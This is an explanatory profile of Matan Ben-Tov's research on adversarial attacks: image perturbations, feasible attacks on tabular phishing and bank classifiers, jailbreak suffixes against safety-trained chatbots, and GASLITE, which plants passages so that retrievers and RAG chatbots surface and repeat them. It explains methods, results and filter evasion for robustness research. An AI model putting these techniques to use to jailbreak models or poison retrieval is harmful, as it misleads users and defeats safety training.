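# Matan Ben-Tov: research on attacks against machine learning models

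## Who Matan Ben-Tov is, and the ideas the work rests on

Matan Ben-Tov is a PhD student in computer science at Tel Aviv University who studies attacks on machine learning models and why they work. Most of the research is on the language models behind chatbots and on search models that find passages by meaning instead of matching words. Ben-Tov's stated aim is "to better understand what makes these models vulnerable to certain attacks".

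Ben-Tov worked as a software engineer during their BSc, and in mid-2026 they were interning at Google alongside their doctorate. They came to the subject in 2022, when they heard Mahmood Sharif, now their PhD advisor, lecture on inputs that fool neural networks and went up to ask whether the problem was still relevant. Ben-Tov tells the story in *NanoPGD* (2025), a short tutorial on one such attack, and adds that practitioners, too, are often surprised that the best current models still have this weakness.

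Sharif is a senior lecturer, roughly an assistant professor, and leads the university's PLUS Group (Privacy, Learning, Usability and Security). The group works mainly where computer security overlaps with machine learning and human behaviour. Before joining Tel Aviv University, Sharif completed a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and spent about two years in the research groups of the software companies VMware and NortonLifeLock. Sharif's earlier papers include a security analysis of near-infrared face recognition and a 2018 study of whether the usual mathematical measures of distance suit this kind of attack.

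Sharif, the only advisor Ben-Tov names, is a co-author on all the work below. Three other people have co-written papers with Ben-Tov. Daniel Deutch of Tel Aviv University and Nave Frost of eBay joined the first one. They had already worked together on counterfactual examples, which explain a model's decision by showing what change to the input would have reversed it, and had argued that such examples improve when they follow the rules of the data. Mor Geva, who studies the inner workings of language models, co-wrote the paper on jailbreaks. Ben-Tov groups the first three papers together on a page of their personal site called *Adversarial Machine Learning*; the fourth is newer.

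- 2024, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy: *CaFA*, by Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, with an open copy following in 2025. It presents an attack on models that classify rows of a table.
- October 2025, ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security: *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, by Ben-Tov and Sharif, first posted in 2024. It tests how easily planted passages reach the top of search results.
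- 2025, Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics: *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, with a conference talk in July 2026. It asks why some strings unlock many harmful requests.
- June 2026, preprint: *TROPT*, by Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), a free software toolbox that gathers attacks on text models under one interface.

Beyond the papers and their code, Ben-Tov's public statements are a personal site, two technical posts on it and some threads on the social network Bluesky. The closest Ben-Tov comes to a policy position is arguing in the papers for publishing attacks. Ben-Tov has no known public statement on AI governance or catastrophic risk.

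### A dog that became a cat

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Researchers first described such examples for images in 2013. In a tutorial, Ben-Tov makes one from a photograph of a dog. The target is an image classifier that gives a probability for each of 1,000 categories, and it ranked first in a public ranking of image models in February 2025. Its top answer for the original photograph was Walker hound, at 28.32%, while Persian cat came 894th, at 0.02%. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier gave Persian cat 97.35% and ranked Walker hound 950th.

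The model receives a photograph as a list of numbers, about 600,000 for this classifier, that give the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, here "Persian cat". The gradient of the loss lists, for each input number, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number went up slightly. Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, but the attack uses them to adjust the image and keeps the weights fixed.

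The method in the tutorial, Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), dates from 2017 and repeats one step:

x ← clip( x − α · sign(∇L(x, cat)) )

x is the image, ∇L is the gradient, and α is the step size, which Ben-Tov sets to one level on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Because the update uses only the gradient's sign, every number moves by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. The clip operation then limits each number to within five levels of its original value. Ben-Tov ran a hundred rounds in under a minute. A change of five levels is too small for a person to notice, but the attack sets the direction of all 600,000 changes together, and their effects add up inside the network.

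An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights, which are needed to compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The main attacks in Ben-Tov's first three papers all use white-box access.

### Tokens, embeddings and attention

Text is harder to attack this way. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change a token slightly the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^100 strings of twenty tokens. Attackers usually get around this by using the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model first converts tokens into. The gradients for these vectors give a rough guide to which token swaps might help. The attacker tests a few hundred swaps on the model, keeps the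 best and repeats the process. A method called HotFlip introduced the idea in 2018, and in 2023 Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) turned it into a well-known attack on chatbots.

In their toolbox paper Ben-Tov and Sharif write all such searches as one problem:

t* = argmin over t of Σᵢ L( M(pᵢ ⊕ t ⊕ sᵢ), yᵢ )

M is the model, t is the string the attacker is looking for, and y is the outcome the attacker wants. The fixed texts p and s come before and after t, and either may be empty. The symbol ⊕ means joining texts end to end. The sum runs over several inputs, so a single string has to do well on all of them. The formula covers very different attacks. In an attack on a chatbot, p is a harmful request and y is a compliant opening such as "Sure, here's how". For a filter that screens out malicious prompts, y is the label "benign", and for a search model, y is an embedding.

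An embedding is a vector that represents a text, and training places the vectors of texts with similar meanings close together. A search system can embed all its passages in advance, embed each query as it arrives, and rank the passages by similarity, even if they share no words with the query. A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results.

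Ben-Tov's other technical post, *Squeezing More Out of Vec2Text with Embedding Space Alignment*, illustrates that a good deal of a text survives in its embedding. Vec2Text is an earlier method that reconstructs a text from its embedding, but it needs compute-intensive training for every new embedding model. To avoid this, Ben-Tov used 5.33 million passages to fit a single linear map from the embeddings of one model, E5, to those of another, GTR, for which a trained Vec2Text already existed. A score for the overlap between original and reconstructed tokens rose from about 10% without the map to 29% with it, compared with 92% for GTR's own embeddings. No E5 text came back word for word, though a passage about the Oregon Desert Trail came back as a garbled sentence about a desert road and travel network. Ben-Tov suggests, cautiously, that the two models' embedding spaces may be similar. A 29%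 overlap is modest support for that, but it is more than one would expect if the two spaces had nothing in common.

Inside a language model, the vector for a token starts out the same wherever the token appears. Attention adds context. At each layer, and for each position in the text, the model computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, and uses them to mix information from those positions into the vector. In "the river bank", the vector for "bank" can take in information from "river" and so move towards the waterside sense. A chatbot computes the first token of its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt. The user's request can affect that token only through the information that attention brings to that position, and the jailbreak paper finds that the most effective attack strings dominate this information.

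Those strings have to overcome safety training. A model trained only to predict text will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one, so developers train it further, on examples and on ratings of its answers, until it tends to refuse requests such as how to build a bomb. This training makes refusal likely but doesn't reliably erase the underlying knowledge. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply anyway, and a jailbreak suffix is a string that does this when added after the request.

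In *NanoPGD*, Ben-Tov treats jailbreaks and the dog photograph as one phenomenon, in which a slight change to the input has a large effect on the output, pushing it away from the training goal. They concede that "slight change", "large effect" and "training goal" are often hard to define precisely. Images at least have an obvious measure of change, the number of brightness levels. Twenty tokens of gibberish after a request are plainly visible, so calling them a slight change is more of an analogy.

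### Why researchers build attacks

The classifier that mistook Masha for a cat was at the top of its ranking. These rankings measure average performance on images that nobody chose to cause errors, so robustness, the ability to withstand inputs chosen by an adversary, needs a separate test. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe adversarial examples as the de facto way to test this, for instance by altering a phishing page until a detector lets it through.

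In such tests, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor. A developer who declares a model safe because a weak attack failed has what security researchers call a false sense of security.

Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how much the choice of attack matters. They ran 14 search methods against four openly available language models, giving each method the same computing budget on the same 15 harmful requests, and ranked the methods by how low they drove the loss. GCG, a common default in safety benchmarks, had an average rank of about 4.5. A lesser-known variant called PAL, which differs from GCG only slightly in how it samples candidate swaps, averaged about 3, a statistically significant lead. HotFlip came last by a wide margin. The ranking also agreed closely with how harmful the models' answers were (a rank correlation of 0.90).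 Ben-Tov and Sharif did not tune each method to each model, so some of the lower-ranked methods might do better with expert tuning.

A second experiment kept the search method fixed and changed other parts of the attack, this time on one model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. The standard attack pushes the model towards a stock opening like "Sure, here's how". When Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced that opening with an answer from an already jailbroken copy of the same model, the median success of the resulting strings on 100 other harmful requests rose by more than half. Adding an objective based on attention hijacking, the subject of Ben-Tov's own jailbreak paper, gave slightly lower success than the standard attack. A prompt layout that earlier researchers had written by hand scored highest, and most of its success came from the layout itself, with the automated search adding little.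 Testing with the standard attack alone would have made the model look considerably safer.

For the same reason, Ben-Tov and Sharif give their attacker white-box access, meaning access to the search model's weights. They want to find the model's worst-case behaviour, which they argue weaker attacks had hidden. They also defend the assumption as realistic for search: seven of the ten best-performing models of this kind were open for anyone to download when they wrote, and one popular model had passed 300 million downloads by February 2025. The assumption is less realistic for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. A successful white-box attack on such a model shows that the flaw exists, but not whether an outsider could find it.

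The toolbox experiments suggest that attackers without access to a model's weights or gradients may do nearly as well as those who have it. One of the 14 methods, RAL, is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers, and it averaged about fifth place, level with GCG. It still needed the model's full output scores, which commercial chatbots generally do not provide. In a separate small trial, Ben-Tov and Sharif had only the embeddings that OpenAI's commercial service returns. They used random search to write ten passages and added them to a collection of eight million. At least one of the ten appeared among the first ten results for most of the Harry Potter queries they had held back for testing.

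## Attacks on classifiers of tabular data

Changing a few pixels of a photograph still produces a photograph, but changing a few values in a row of a table can produce an impossible row, because the columns depend on one another. The phishing detector that Ben-Tov and colleagues attacked receives a row of numbers computed from a web page, such as the length of the address, the share of links that lead nowhere and the share that lead to other sites. An attack might change the row so that 100% of the links lead nowhere and 20% lead to other sites. The detector may well label that row legitimate, but nobody can build the page, since a link can't do both.

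A test that counts impossible rows as successful attacks makes the classifier look weaker than it is. Some researchers avoid this problem by altering real objects, such as malicious programs or PDF files, but then every kind of object needs its own attack. CaFA (Cost-aware Feasible Attack) works on the rows of any table. It learns the rules of the data and tries to produce feasible examples, meaning adversarial examples that satisfy those rules. The attacker has white-box access to the classifier and a sample of the data to learn from.

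### Learning the rules of a table

Some rules come with the table: a yes/no column can't hold 0.5. CaFA has to learn the relations between columns, and it expresses them as denial constraints. A denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold together for a pair of rows:

for all rows x, x′: not (p₁ and p₂ and … and pₖ)

Each condition p compares a value in x with the value in the same column of x′, using =, ≠, <, >, ≤ or ≥. For example, in a bank's records of its marketing campaigns, a constraint might rule out two clients with the same number of earlier contacts but different results from the previous campaign. To test an altered row, CaFA pairs it with a real one. If the real client had no earlier contacts and the result "unknown", the constraint becomes a rule about the altered row alone, whose result must also be "unknown" if it has zero earlier contacts.

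CaFA finds the constraints with FastADC, an existing database algorithm. FastADC accepts constraints that up to 1% of the data violate, so a few malformed records don't eliminate a useful one. CaFA then ranks the constraints, favouring short ones with broad support in the data, and keeps the top 5,000.

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, had used an older method by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It starts with every possible rule of a given form and removes each rule that any row of the data breaks. In their network-traffic example, the remaining rules allow the SSH service only over the TCP protocol and NTP only over UDP, while DNS can use either. The number of possible rules grows so fast that in practice they used only the most permissive form, and they first sorted continuous numbers into bins.

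Ben-Tov and colleagues compared denial constraints with Valiant constraints on 1,500 bank records that they had kept out of the mining. They measured completeness, the share of real rows that satisfy every constraint, and soundness, the share of altered rows that the constraints reject. To make the altered rows, they took rows that satisfied the constraints and changed them to break a rule known to hold in the data. The denial constraints scored 88.3% for completeness and 75.1% for soundness. The 51,000 Valiant constraints scored 99.1% and 7.9%, so they accepted almost every real row but also 92% of the altered ones. A set of only 100 denial constraints did about as well as the Valiant set, while a set of 3.5 million rejected every altered row but also 86% of the real ones.

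The soundness figure depends on four known rules, which Deutch and Frost identified in earlier work. Two tie the number of earlier contacts to the previous result. The other two are that students are single and at most 35, and that administrators have a secondary education. Nearly all the bank's clients fit these, but a married student of 40 is still possible. The score therefore measures both whether a row is possible and whether it is typical.

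### Altering the row

The second stage adapts PGD, the method used in *NanoPGD* to make a classifier label a dog as a cat. PGD changes every number by the same amount, which suits pixels because they share one scale. Table columns have different scales, so a change of 1 is trivial for the length of an address but enormous for a proportion between 0 and 1.

Ben-Tov and colleagues' version, TabPGD, therefore multiplies each step by the column's range, Rᵢ, and limits the total change in the same proportion:

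x′ᵢ ← x′ᵢ + α · Rᵢ · sign(∂L/∂x′ᵢ), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / Rᵢ ≤ ε

The step now has a plus sign because the attack tries to raise L, the loss for the correct label. Ben-Tov and colleagues set ε to 1/30. A value in a column that spans 1,200 may then move by up to 40 in either direction, and a proportion by up to about 0.033. The step size α is a hundredth of ε, so a hundred rounds are just enough to cover the permitted distance.

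TabPGD rounds values in whole-number columns and keeps every value within its column's permitted range. Categories such as a client's job can't change by small amounts, so it adds up the gradients for each category over the attack's iterations and picks the one with the largest total. The limit of 1/30 doesn't apply to categories, which can switch freely.

CaFA limits those switches by also reducing the number of columns changed, since each extra column may require a different kind of work from the attacker. After each run of TabPGD, it scores every column by multiplying the column's gradient by its change and dividing by its range. It then freezes the column with the lowest score and runs the attack again, up to 30 times. Freezing columns also helped with feasibility, raising the share of altered rows in the phishing data that satisfied the denial constraints from 19% to 50% before CaFA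 had used those constraints.

In the final stage, a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions, repairs the rows that still break a constraint. CaFA has the solver change as few columns as possible, up to half of them, and holds the rest fixed. This step doesn't use the classifier, so a repair can undo the attack. On the phishing data, the repairs raised the share of rows satisfying the constraints from 50% to 93% but lowered the share that fooled the classifier from 94% to 64%. The share that did both rose from 47% to 59%.

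### How often it worked

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on three public datasets. One covers 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing (10 columns). The bank data cover 45,000 clients and whether they bought a service (11 columns). The "adult" data cover 32,500 people and whether their income exceeds a threshold (13 columns). For each dataset, the team trained a standard neural network and TabNet, which is designed for tables. All six models were 86% to 96% accurate on unaltered rows. The table gives the standard network's results, averaged over three runs with 1,000 rows each.

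| Dataset | Plain PGD, fools the model | Plain PGD, feasible and fools the model | Best other attack, feasible and fools the model | CaFA, feasible and fools the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 100% | 0.3% | 43.5% | 58.5% |
| Bank | 100% | 4.9% | 14.1% | 27.3% |
| Adult | 100% | 3.5% | 25.4% | 32.4% |

The gap between the first two columns of results is the argument for the whole project. Measured the usual way, plain PGD succeeds every time, but almost none of the rows it produces are feasible. Plain PGD is an extreme baseline, though, because Ben-Tov and colleagues let it move each value by up to 100 regardless of the column's scale. The other attacks are a fairer comparison. On the phishing data, the strongest of these was MoEvA2, an evolutionary search that scored 15 points below CaFA even though it also used the denial constraints. On the bank data, the strongest was plain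 PGD followed by CaFA's repair step. Without freezing columns, CaFA did even better on the phishing data (67.0%) and about the same elsewhere, but it changed more columns.

CaFA also led on TabNet, with 44.1%, 17.6% and 43.7% on the three datasets. But when neither attack could use the constraints, MoEvA2 did better on two of the three.

"Feasible" in these results means satisfying the mined constraints, and about 12% of real bank clients don't satisfy them. Some altered bank rows counted as failures may therefore have been possible, so the low success rate on the bank data is weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

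### Do constraints make a model robust?

Sheatsley and colleagues had concluded that constraints on the data make models more robust. On phishing and network-intrusion data, up to 82% of the examples that PGD produced broke the learned constraints, and making the examples comply restored as much as 34% of the model's accuracy. They argued that the usual attacks, which ignore such constraints, overstate the danger where data have a rigid structure. A year earlier, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), by Sheatsley and a partly different team, had reported success rates above 95% and concluded that constrained domains are as vulnerable as any other.

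Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA again on the phishing data, using Valiant constraints instead of denial constraints. It succeeded on 87.6% of samples, whereas Sheatsley and colleagues reported success on at most 60%. On the bank and adult data, it succeeded on 87.8% and 83.2% of samples, respectively.

The comparison is inexact because CaFA's repair step could change up to half the columns, while Sheatsley and colleagues allowed 20%, or two columns out of ten. The two teams also sorted continuous values into bins differently. Sheatsley and colleagues had published no code, and when Ben-Tov and colleagues rebuilt their PGD attack, it reached only 32.4%. Careful tuning alone brought ordinary PGD to 67.1%, above the earlier figure, so testing with a weak attack can make a model seem more secure than it is.

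But Valiant constraints are also easy to satisfy. They catch few broken rows, and they miss any change that stays inside one bin, which favours an attack that makes small changes. Before any repair, 77.7% of CaFA's phishing examples fooled the model and satisfied the constraints. Denial constraints were much harder to satisfy. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested different sets of them on the bank data and scored each set by combining completeness and soundness. CaFA succeeded about 78% of the time with a set that scored 13%, and about 30% of the time with one that scored 80%.

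Part of that drop occurs because the stricter set also rejects real rows. The drop still supports a version of Sheatsley and colleagues' position. Their evidence that Valiant constraints protect a model doesn't hold under a stronger attack, but constraints that describe the data better do seem to make attacks considerably harder.

### Eleven phishing pages

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could turn an altered row back into a working page, which these results don't show. They collected 11 real phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive. Their own detector had caught all 11. They then tried to edit each page by hand to match its altered row. With CaFA's best versions, they got six of the 11 pages (about 55%) past the detector. The edited pages looked the same to a visitor.

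The mined constraints did not help, since a version of CaFA that only kept the number of changed columns low did at least as well as the full system. The constraints captured coarse facts, such as that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler dependencies between the percentages of links. Some of these dependencies involve sums of percentages, which a denial constraint can't express because it can only compare values. A row repaired to fit the incomplete constraints could therefore still be impossible to build.

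Eleven pages are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and Ben-Tov and colleagues judged for themselves which rows they could implement. They attacked a detector they had trained themselves on ten columns, with full access to its weights. A deployed filter would usually be used with other checks, and they suggest testing such complete systems. They also discuss adversarial training, in which a developer trains the model on attack examples. CaFA may be too slow for this, because the solver would have to run for every batch of training data.

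### Later work

FastADC's speed also limits the size of table that CaFA can handle. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible conditions, and CaFA's three datasets have at most 13 columns. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) used tables of 28 to 186 columns. They considered CaFA relevant but ruled it out because FastADC could not handle the number of constraints.

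Djilani and colleagues instead used CAA, an attack from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) that takes its constraints ready-made from a benchmark. CAA runs a fast gradient attack and then MoEvA, the evolutionary search used by one of CaFA's rivals. They tested it on two foundation models, which learn from large numbers of synthetic tables and can then classify a new table without further training. On credit-scoring data, CAA cut the models' accuracy on the class under attack to 8.5% and 10.2%, while the most robust specialised model kept 52.6%. CAA can therefore attack tables that CaFA can't, provided that someone has already written down the constraints. Djilani and colleagues did not compare the two attacks directly.

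*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used CaFA on the same three small datasets to compare neural networks with kernel machines, an older family of models that classify an input by its similarity to training examples. Yadav and colleagues found kernel machines more robust on the phishing and bank data and the neural network more robust on the adult data. With a bound of 0.03, close to CaFA's original setting, the network kept 61.3% accuracy on the adult data and a standard kernel machine kept 45.4%. On the phishing data, the standard kernel machine was slightly behind the network (36.8% against 38.1%), and only a variant that learns which features matter was clearly ahead, at 56.4%. Small differences in these results don't mean much, because accuracy was calculated only on the rows that satisfied the constraints at each stage, so the figures before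 and after an attack describe different groups of rows. In one bank test, accuracy rose after the attack, from 87.8% to 90.3%.

Most attacks on tabular data still adapt methods made for images. A literature review, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), counted 13 such adaptations among 19 gradient-based attacks. Attacks vary in how realistic they keep the data. The testing tool in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) rounds values that should be whole numbers, checks that each category column holds exactly one category, and gives less weight to implausibly large changes. These checks treat columns separately, so the page with 100% empty links and 20% external links could still pass. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tests attacks on network-traffic data, leaves realistic constraints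 to future work.

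## Planting passages in embedding-based search

Many search systems index text that outsiders can write, such as Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and published code. Corpus poisoning means adding crafted passages to the collection that a retriever searches, without changing the retriever itself. The attacker wants a chosen message, such as a false claim about a politician, to appear near the top when people search for related topics.

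Many chatbots now search too. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever picks the passages most similar to the user's question, and a language model uses them to write its answer. A planted passage can then shape the answer even if the user never sees the passage.

Embedding-based search ranks passages by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. A search page might show the top ten passages, while a chatbot might pass only the top three to its language model. GASLITE, an attack that Ben-Tov and Sharif presented in 2025, adds a string after the attacker's unchanged message to move the passage's embedding closer to those of the target queries. The attacker has white-box access to the retriever but can't alter it or read the collection of passages.

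Attackers rarely know exactly what people will type, so Ben-Tov and Sharif tested three levels of knowledge. At the first, the attacker knows the exact query. At the second, the attacker knows only the concept, such as Harry Potter or mortgages, and has a sample of queries about it. At the third, the attacker knows almost nothing and targets queries on every subject, again with only a sample. Earlier attacks mostly targeted a single known query or all queries at once. Ben-Tov and Sharif focus on concepts because people who promote something usually want to reach an audience with a particular interest, however those people word their queries.

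### Aiming at the average query

A planted passage enters the top k results for a query if it is more similar to the query than the passage now in kth place. The attacker would like to clear that bar for as many queries as possible:

maximise over p: the share of queries q in the sample with q · p > ε(q)

Here q and p are the embeddings of a query and the planted passage, and ε(q) is the bar for that query. The attacker can't calculate ε(q) without seeing the collection. Counting successes also gives the search no direction, because a near miss counts the same as a passage on the wrong subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore maximise the total similarity instead, and the sum simplifies:

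Σ (q · p) = (Σ q) · p = n (q̄ · p)

where n is the number of sample queries and q̄ is the average of their embeddings. However many queries there are, the attacker has just one target vector. Among passage embeddings of equal length, the best is the one that points in the same direction as q̄.

Suppose two queries have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Their average is (0.8, 0.4), which becomes about (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length 1. A passage with this embedding has a similarity of 0.89 to each query. A passage with the same embedding as the first query scores 1 on that query but only 0.6 on the second. If a passage needs a score of 0.85 to appear in the results for either query, the average passage appears for both and the other passage only for the first. If it needs 0.95, the average passage appears for neither, while the other still appears for the first.

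The average is therefore the best target for total similarity but not always for the number of successes. In the tests, total similarity and the number of successes rose together as the attack ran, which supports using the average as a shortcut. When the attacker can plant several passages, Ben-Tov and Sharif group similar sample queries and aim one passage at the average of each group.

GASLITE searches for text whose embedding lies near the target by repeatedly swapping tokens, guided by the model's gradients, much as GCG does for jailbreaks. Ben-Tov's Vec2Text project addressed a related problem, reconstructing a text from its embedding. Vec2Text is meant to recover one particular text, whereas a poisoner can use any text that carries the message and has an embedding close enough to the target. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on protecting embeddings, describes similar reconstruction methods from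 2025, including one that aligns two embedding spaces using only a few known pairs. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that progress in reconstruction could lead to more efficient attacks.

### Results on nine retrievers

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine popular retrievers on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. For the first level, they planted one passage for each of 50 queries. GASLITE's passage ranked first for every query on all nine models, while the message alone never reached the top ten. Adding the query itself after the message, an old trick for gaming search engines, reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the model. An attack that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023 did so for 27% to 100%.

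For the second level, they chose eight concepts, including vaccines, Boston and the iPhone. They used half the queries about each concept to craft ten passages and kept the other half for testing. Ten passages are about one millionth of the collection. For the third level, they planted 100 passages and tested them on about 7,000 queries on all subjects. The table shows the share of test queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top ten results.

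| Retriever | Similarity measure | Concept queries, 10 passages | Broad queries, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | Cosine | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 37.9% | 0.9% |
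| aMPNet | Cosine | 26.5% | 0.5% |

When targeting queries about a concept, GASLITE succeeded for more than half the test queries on six of the nine models. Zhong and colleagues' attack had an average success rate of 16% across the models, and filling the passage with sample queries averaged 1%. Some of GASLITE's success came from popular queries that closely resembled ones in the attacker's sample. When Ben-Tov and Sharif kept only the 30% of test queries least like the sample, GASLITE's success rate fell from 64% to 57% for the iPhone and from 72% to 59% for mortgages. The attacker may not need real queries, since samples written by a language model sometimes worked about as well.

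Broad queries were much harder to target. Only four of the nine models fall in the 5% to 20% range that Ben-Tov and Sharif report for most models; the two Contriever models are far above it and three are below. The two-dimensional example shows why breadth matters. If the second query were (0, 1), which has nothing in common with the first, the best passage would have a similarity of only 0.71 to each.

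A low rate can also mean that the search for text fell short. To tell which explanation applied, Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated how planted passages would rank if their embeddings matched the targets exactly, without finding any text. On broad queries, Arctic's rate would rise from 18.6% to 81.1% and E5's from 9.5% to 47.1%, so a better search could make attacks on both far more successful. MiniLM's would rise only from 0.9% to 1.3%. On concept queries, GASLITE came close to the rates for exact matches.

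### A chatbot and an invented phone

Ben-Tov and Sharif also attacked OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that answers questions from documents its users upload. They gave it the seven Harry Potter books, with ten passages hidden at random places in the first. The passages described Harry as a self-absorbed hero who did not deserve his fame. The researchers had crafted them for the MS MARCO tests and reused them unchanged, although OpenWebUI split the books in its own way.

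They then asked 20 questions about Harry's character. The application retrieved a planted passage for 13 questions (65%), compared with one (5%) when they planted the same message without GASLITE's added text. The answers turned negative about Harry for seven questions (35%), compared with none for the plain message. The rates are rough because the sample is small, but the results show that the passages can still be retrieved when the collection and queries change, and that retrieving a passage doesn't guarantee that the language model's answer will reflect it.

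In the second case, the researchers invented a phone brand and added ten passages promoting it to MS MARCO, along with 200 passages promoting real competitors. The advertisement jokingly praised a phone that deletes its owner's most important photos. A language model wrote 150 questions that a phone buyer might ask, and the researchers used half of them to optimise the ten passages. On the other half, ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached E5's top ten, while the ten optimised versions appeared there for 76.2% of questions. Passages mentioning the iPhone, of which the collection had about 115,000, appeared for 75.0%. The same language model wrote both halves of the questions, so they may resemble each other more than real shoppers' questions would.

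### Why some retrievers are easier to attack

The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. Retrievers that use cosine similarity compare only the vectors' directions. Retrievers that use the dot product also give a longer passage vector a higher score for every query it roughly points towards. In the example, doubling the length of the average passage's vector raises its similarity to both queries from 0.89 to about 1.8, well above either bar.

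Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE exploits this. Its passages for dot-product models had unusually long vectors, and the models that allowed the longest ones were the most vulnerable. But the similarity measure only partly explains why some models are more vulnerable than others. On concept queries, the attack worked better against Arctic and E5, which use cosine, than against ANCE and mMPNet, which use the dot product. Ben-Tov and Sharif don't know why only some dot-product models allow such long vectors. They also warn that many earlier studies tested attacks on Contriever, which is so vulnerable that results on it are weak evidence about other retrievers.

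Ben-Tov and Sharif also suggest that anisotropy makes some models easier to attack. In an anisotropic model, embeddings crowd into a few directions, so even unrelated texts look similar, and one planted passage may be close to many queries at once. On E5, toxic statements unrelated to the test queries had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to them, compared with 0.02 on MiniLM. E5 was also easier to attack, with a single planted passage reaching the top ten for 43% of concept queries, compared with 12% on MiniLM.

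Crowding can't be the full explanation, because genuine passages crowd together too, which raises the similarity a planted passage needs to rank highly. On their own, the toxic statements never reached E5's top ten, despite their similarity of 0.69. Ben-Tov and Sharif report only a correlation and leave the cause to later work, though they suggest that developers try training retrievers to spread out their embeddings.

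Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, looked for the same pattern in newer models, most of them adapted from large language models. Across seven retrievers, crowding correlated strongly with vulnerability to planted passages on MS MARCO (r = 0.91), but they report no clear link on their two other datasets. They then retrained a small retriever to spread its embeddings out. In one test collection, the average similarity between its embeddings fell from 0.80 to 0.14 with no loss of search quality, but the model was no more robust to misspelt or reworded queries. They did not repeat the planted-passage attack on the retrained model, so it remains unknown whether spreading embeddings out protects against it.

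### Does the attacker need the model's weights?

GASLITE's passages rarely worked on a retriever other than the one they were made for, unless the two were closely related. Li and colleagues found the same with an older attack. For every pairing of eight models, they planted 50 passages made for one retriever in the collection of the other, and the passages reached the top 20 for fewer than 1% of queries. With white-box access, the same number of passages succeeded for 89% to 99.5% of queries on Contriever but for none on GTE. GTE may be robust, or the older attack may be too weak to work on it. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested newer models with GASLITE on the easier concept queries and found success rates between 20% and 53%.

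Planted passages transfer poorly between retrievers, so a company might try to protect itself by keeping its choice of retriever secret. Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) tested this defense in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, with an attack that uses the same poor transfer to identify the retriever. The attacker prepares queries that should bring up Harry Potter passages on one particular retriever and on no other, then sends them to the hidden system. If the answers are about Harry Potter, the attacker has probably identified the model.

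Garra and colleagues tested 53 retrievers. The attacker had 19 of them as candidates and had to label the other 34 "unknown". Seeing only the chatbot's answers, the attacker was right about 49 of the 53 (92.5%). In OpenWebUI, which rewrites queries before searching, the attacker was right about 44 (83%). Always answering "unknown" would score 64%, so the results for the 19 candidates are more informative. In OpenWebUI, the attacker identified 16 of them. The method takes 190 queries. Garra and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search.

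Attackers who know which openly available model a system uses can download it and have white-box access. For models that companies keep on their own servers, *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) showed that the embeddings a commercial service returns can be enough for an attack. Its attack used no weights or gradients and got planted text retrieved nearly every time across eight embedding models and 11 test collections. The attack targets one known query at a time, the easiest of Ben-Tov and Sharif's three levels.

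An attacker targeting a known query may not need access to the model. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found that planted passages that simply repeated the query reached the top ten for every query on two small collections. White-box access therefore matters most for attacks on a whole concept, though the small trial on OpenAI's embeddings in the toolbox paper suggests that even these attacks can sometimes work without it.

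### Defences and the case for publishing

GASLITE's added text usually reads as gibberish, so a filter that flags passages to which a language model assigns unusually low probability catches it. For models that compare vectors by dot product, removing passages with unusually long vectors also works. Ben-Tov and Sharif then adapted the attack to evade each filter, with varying success.

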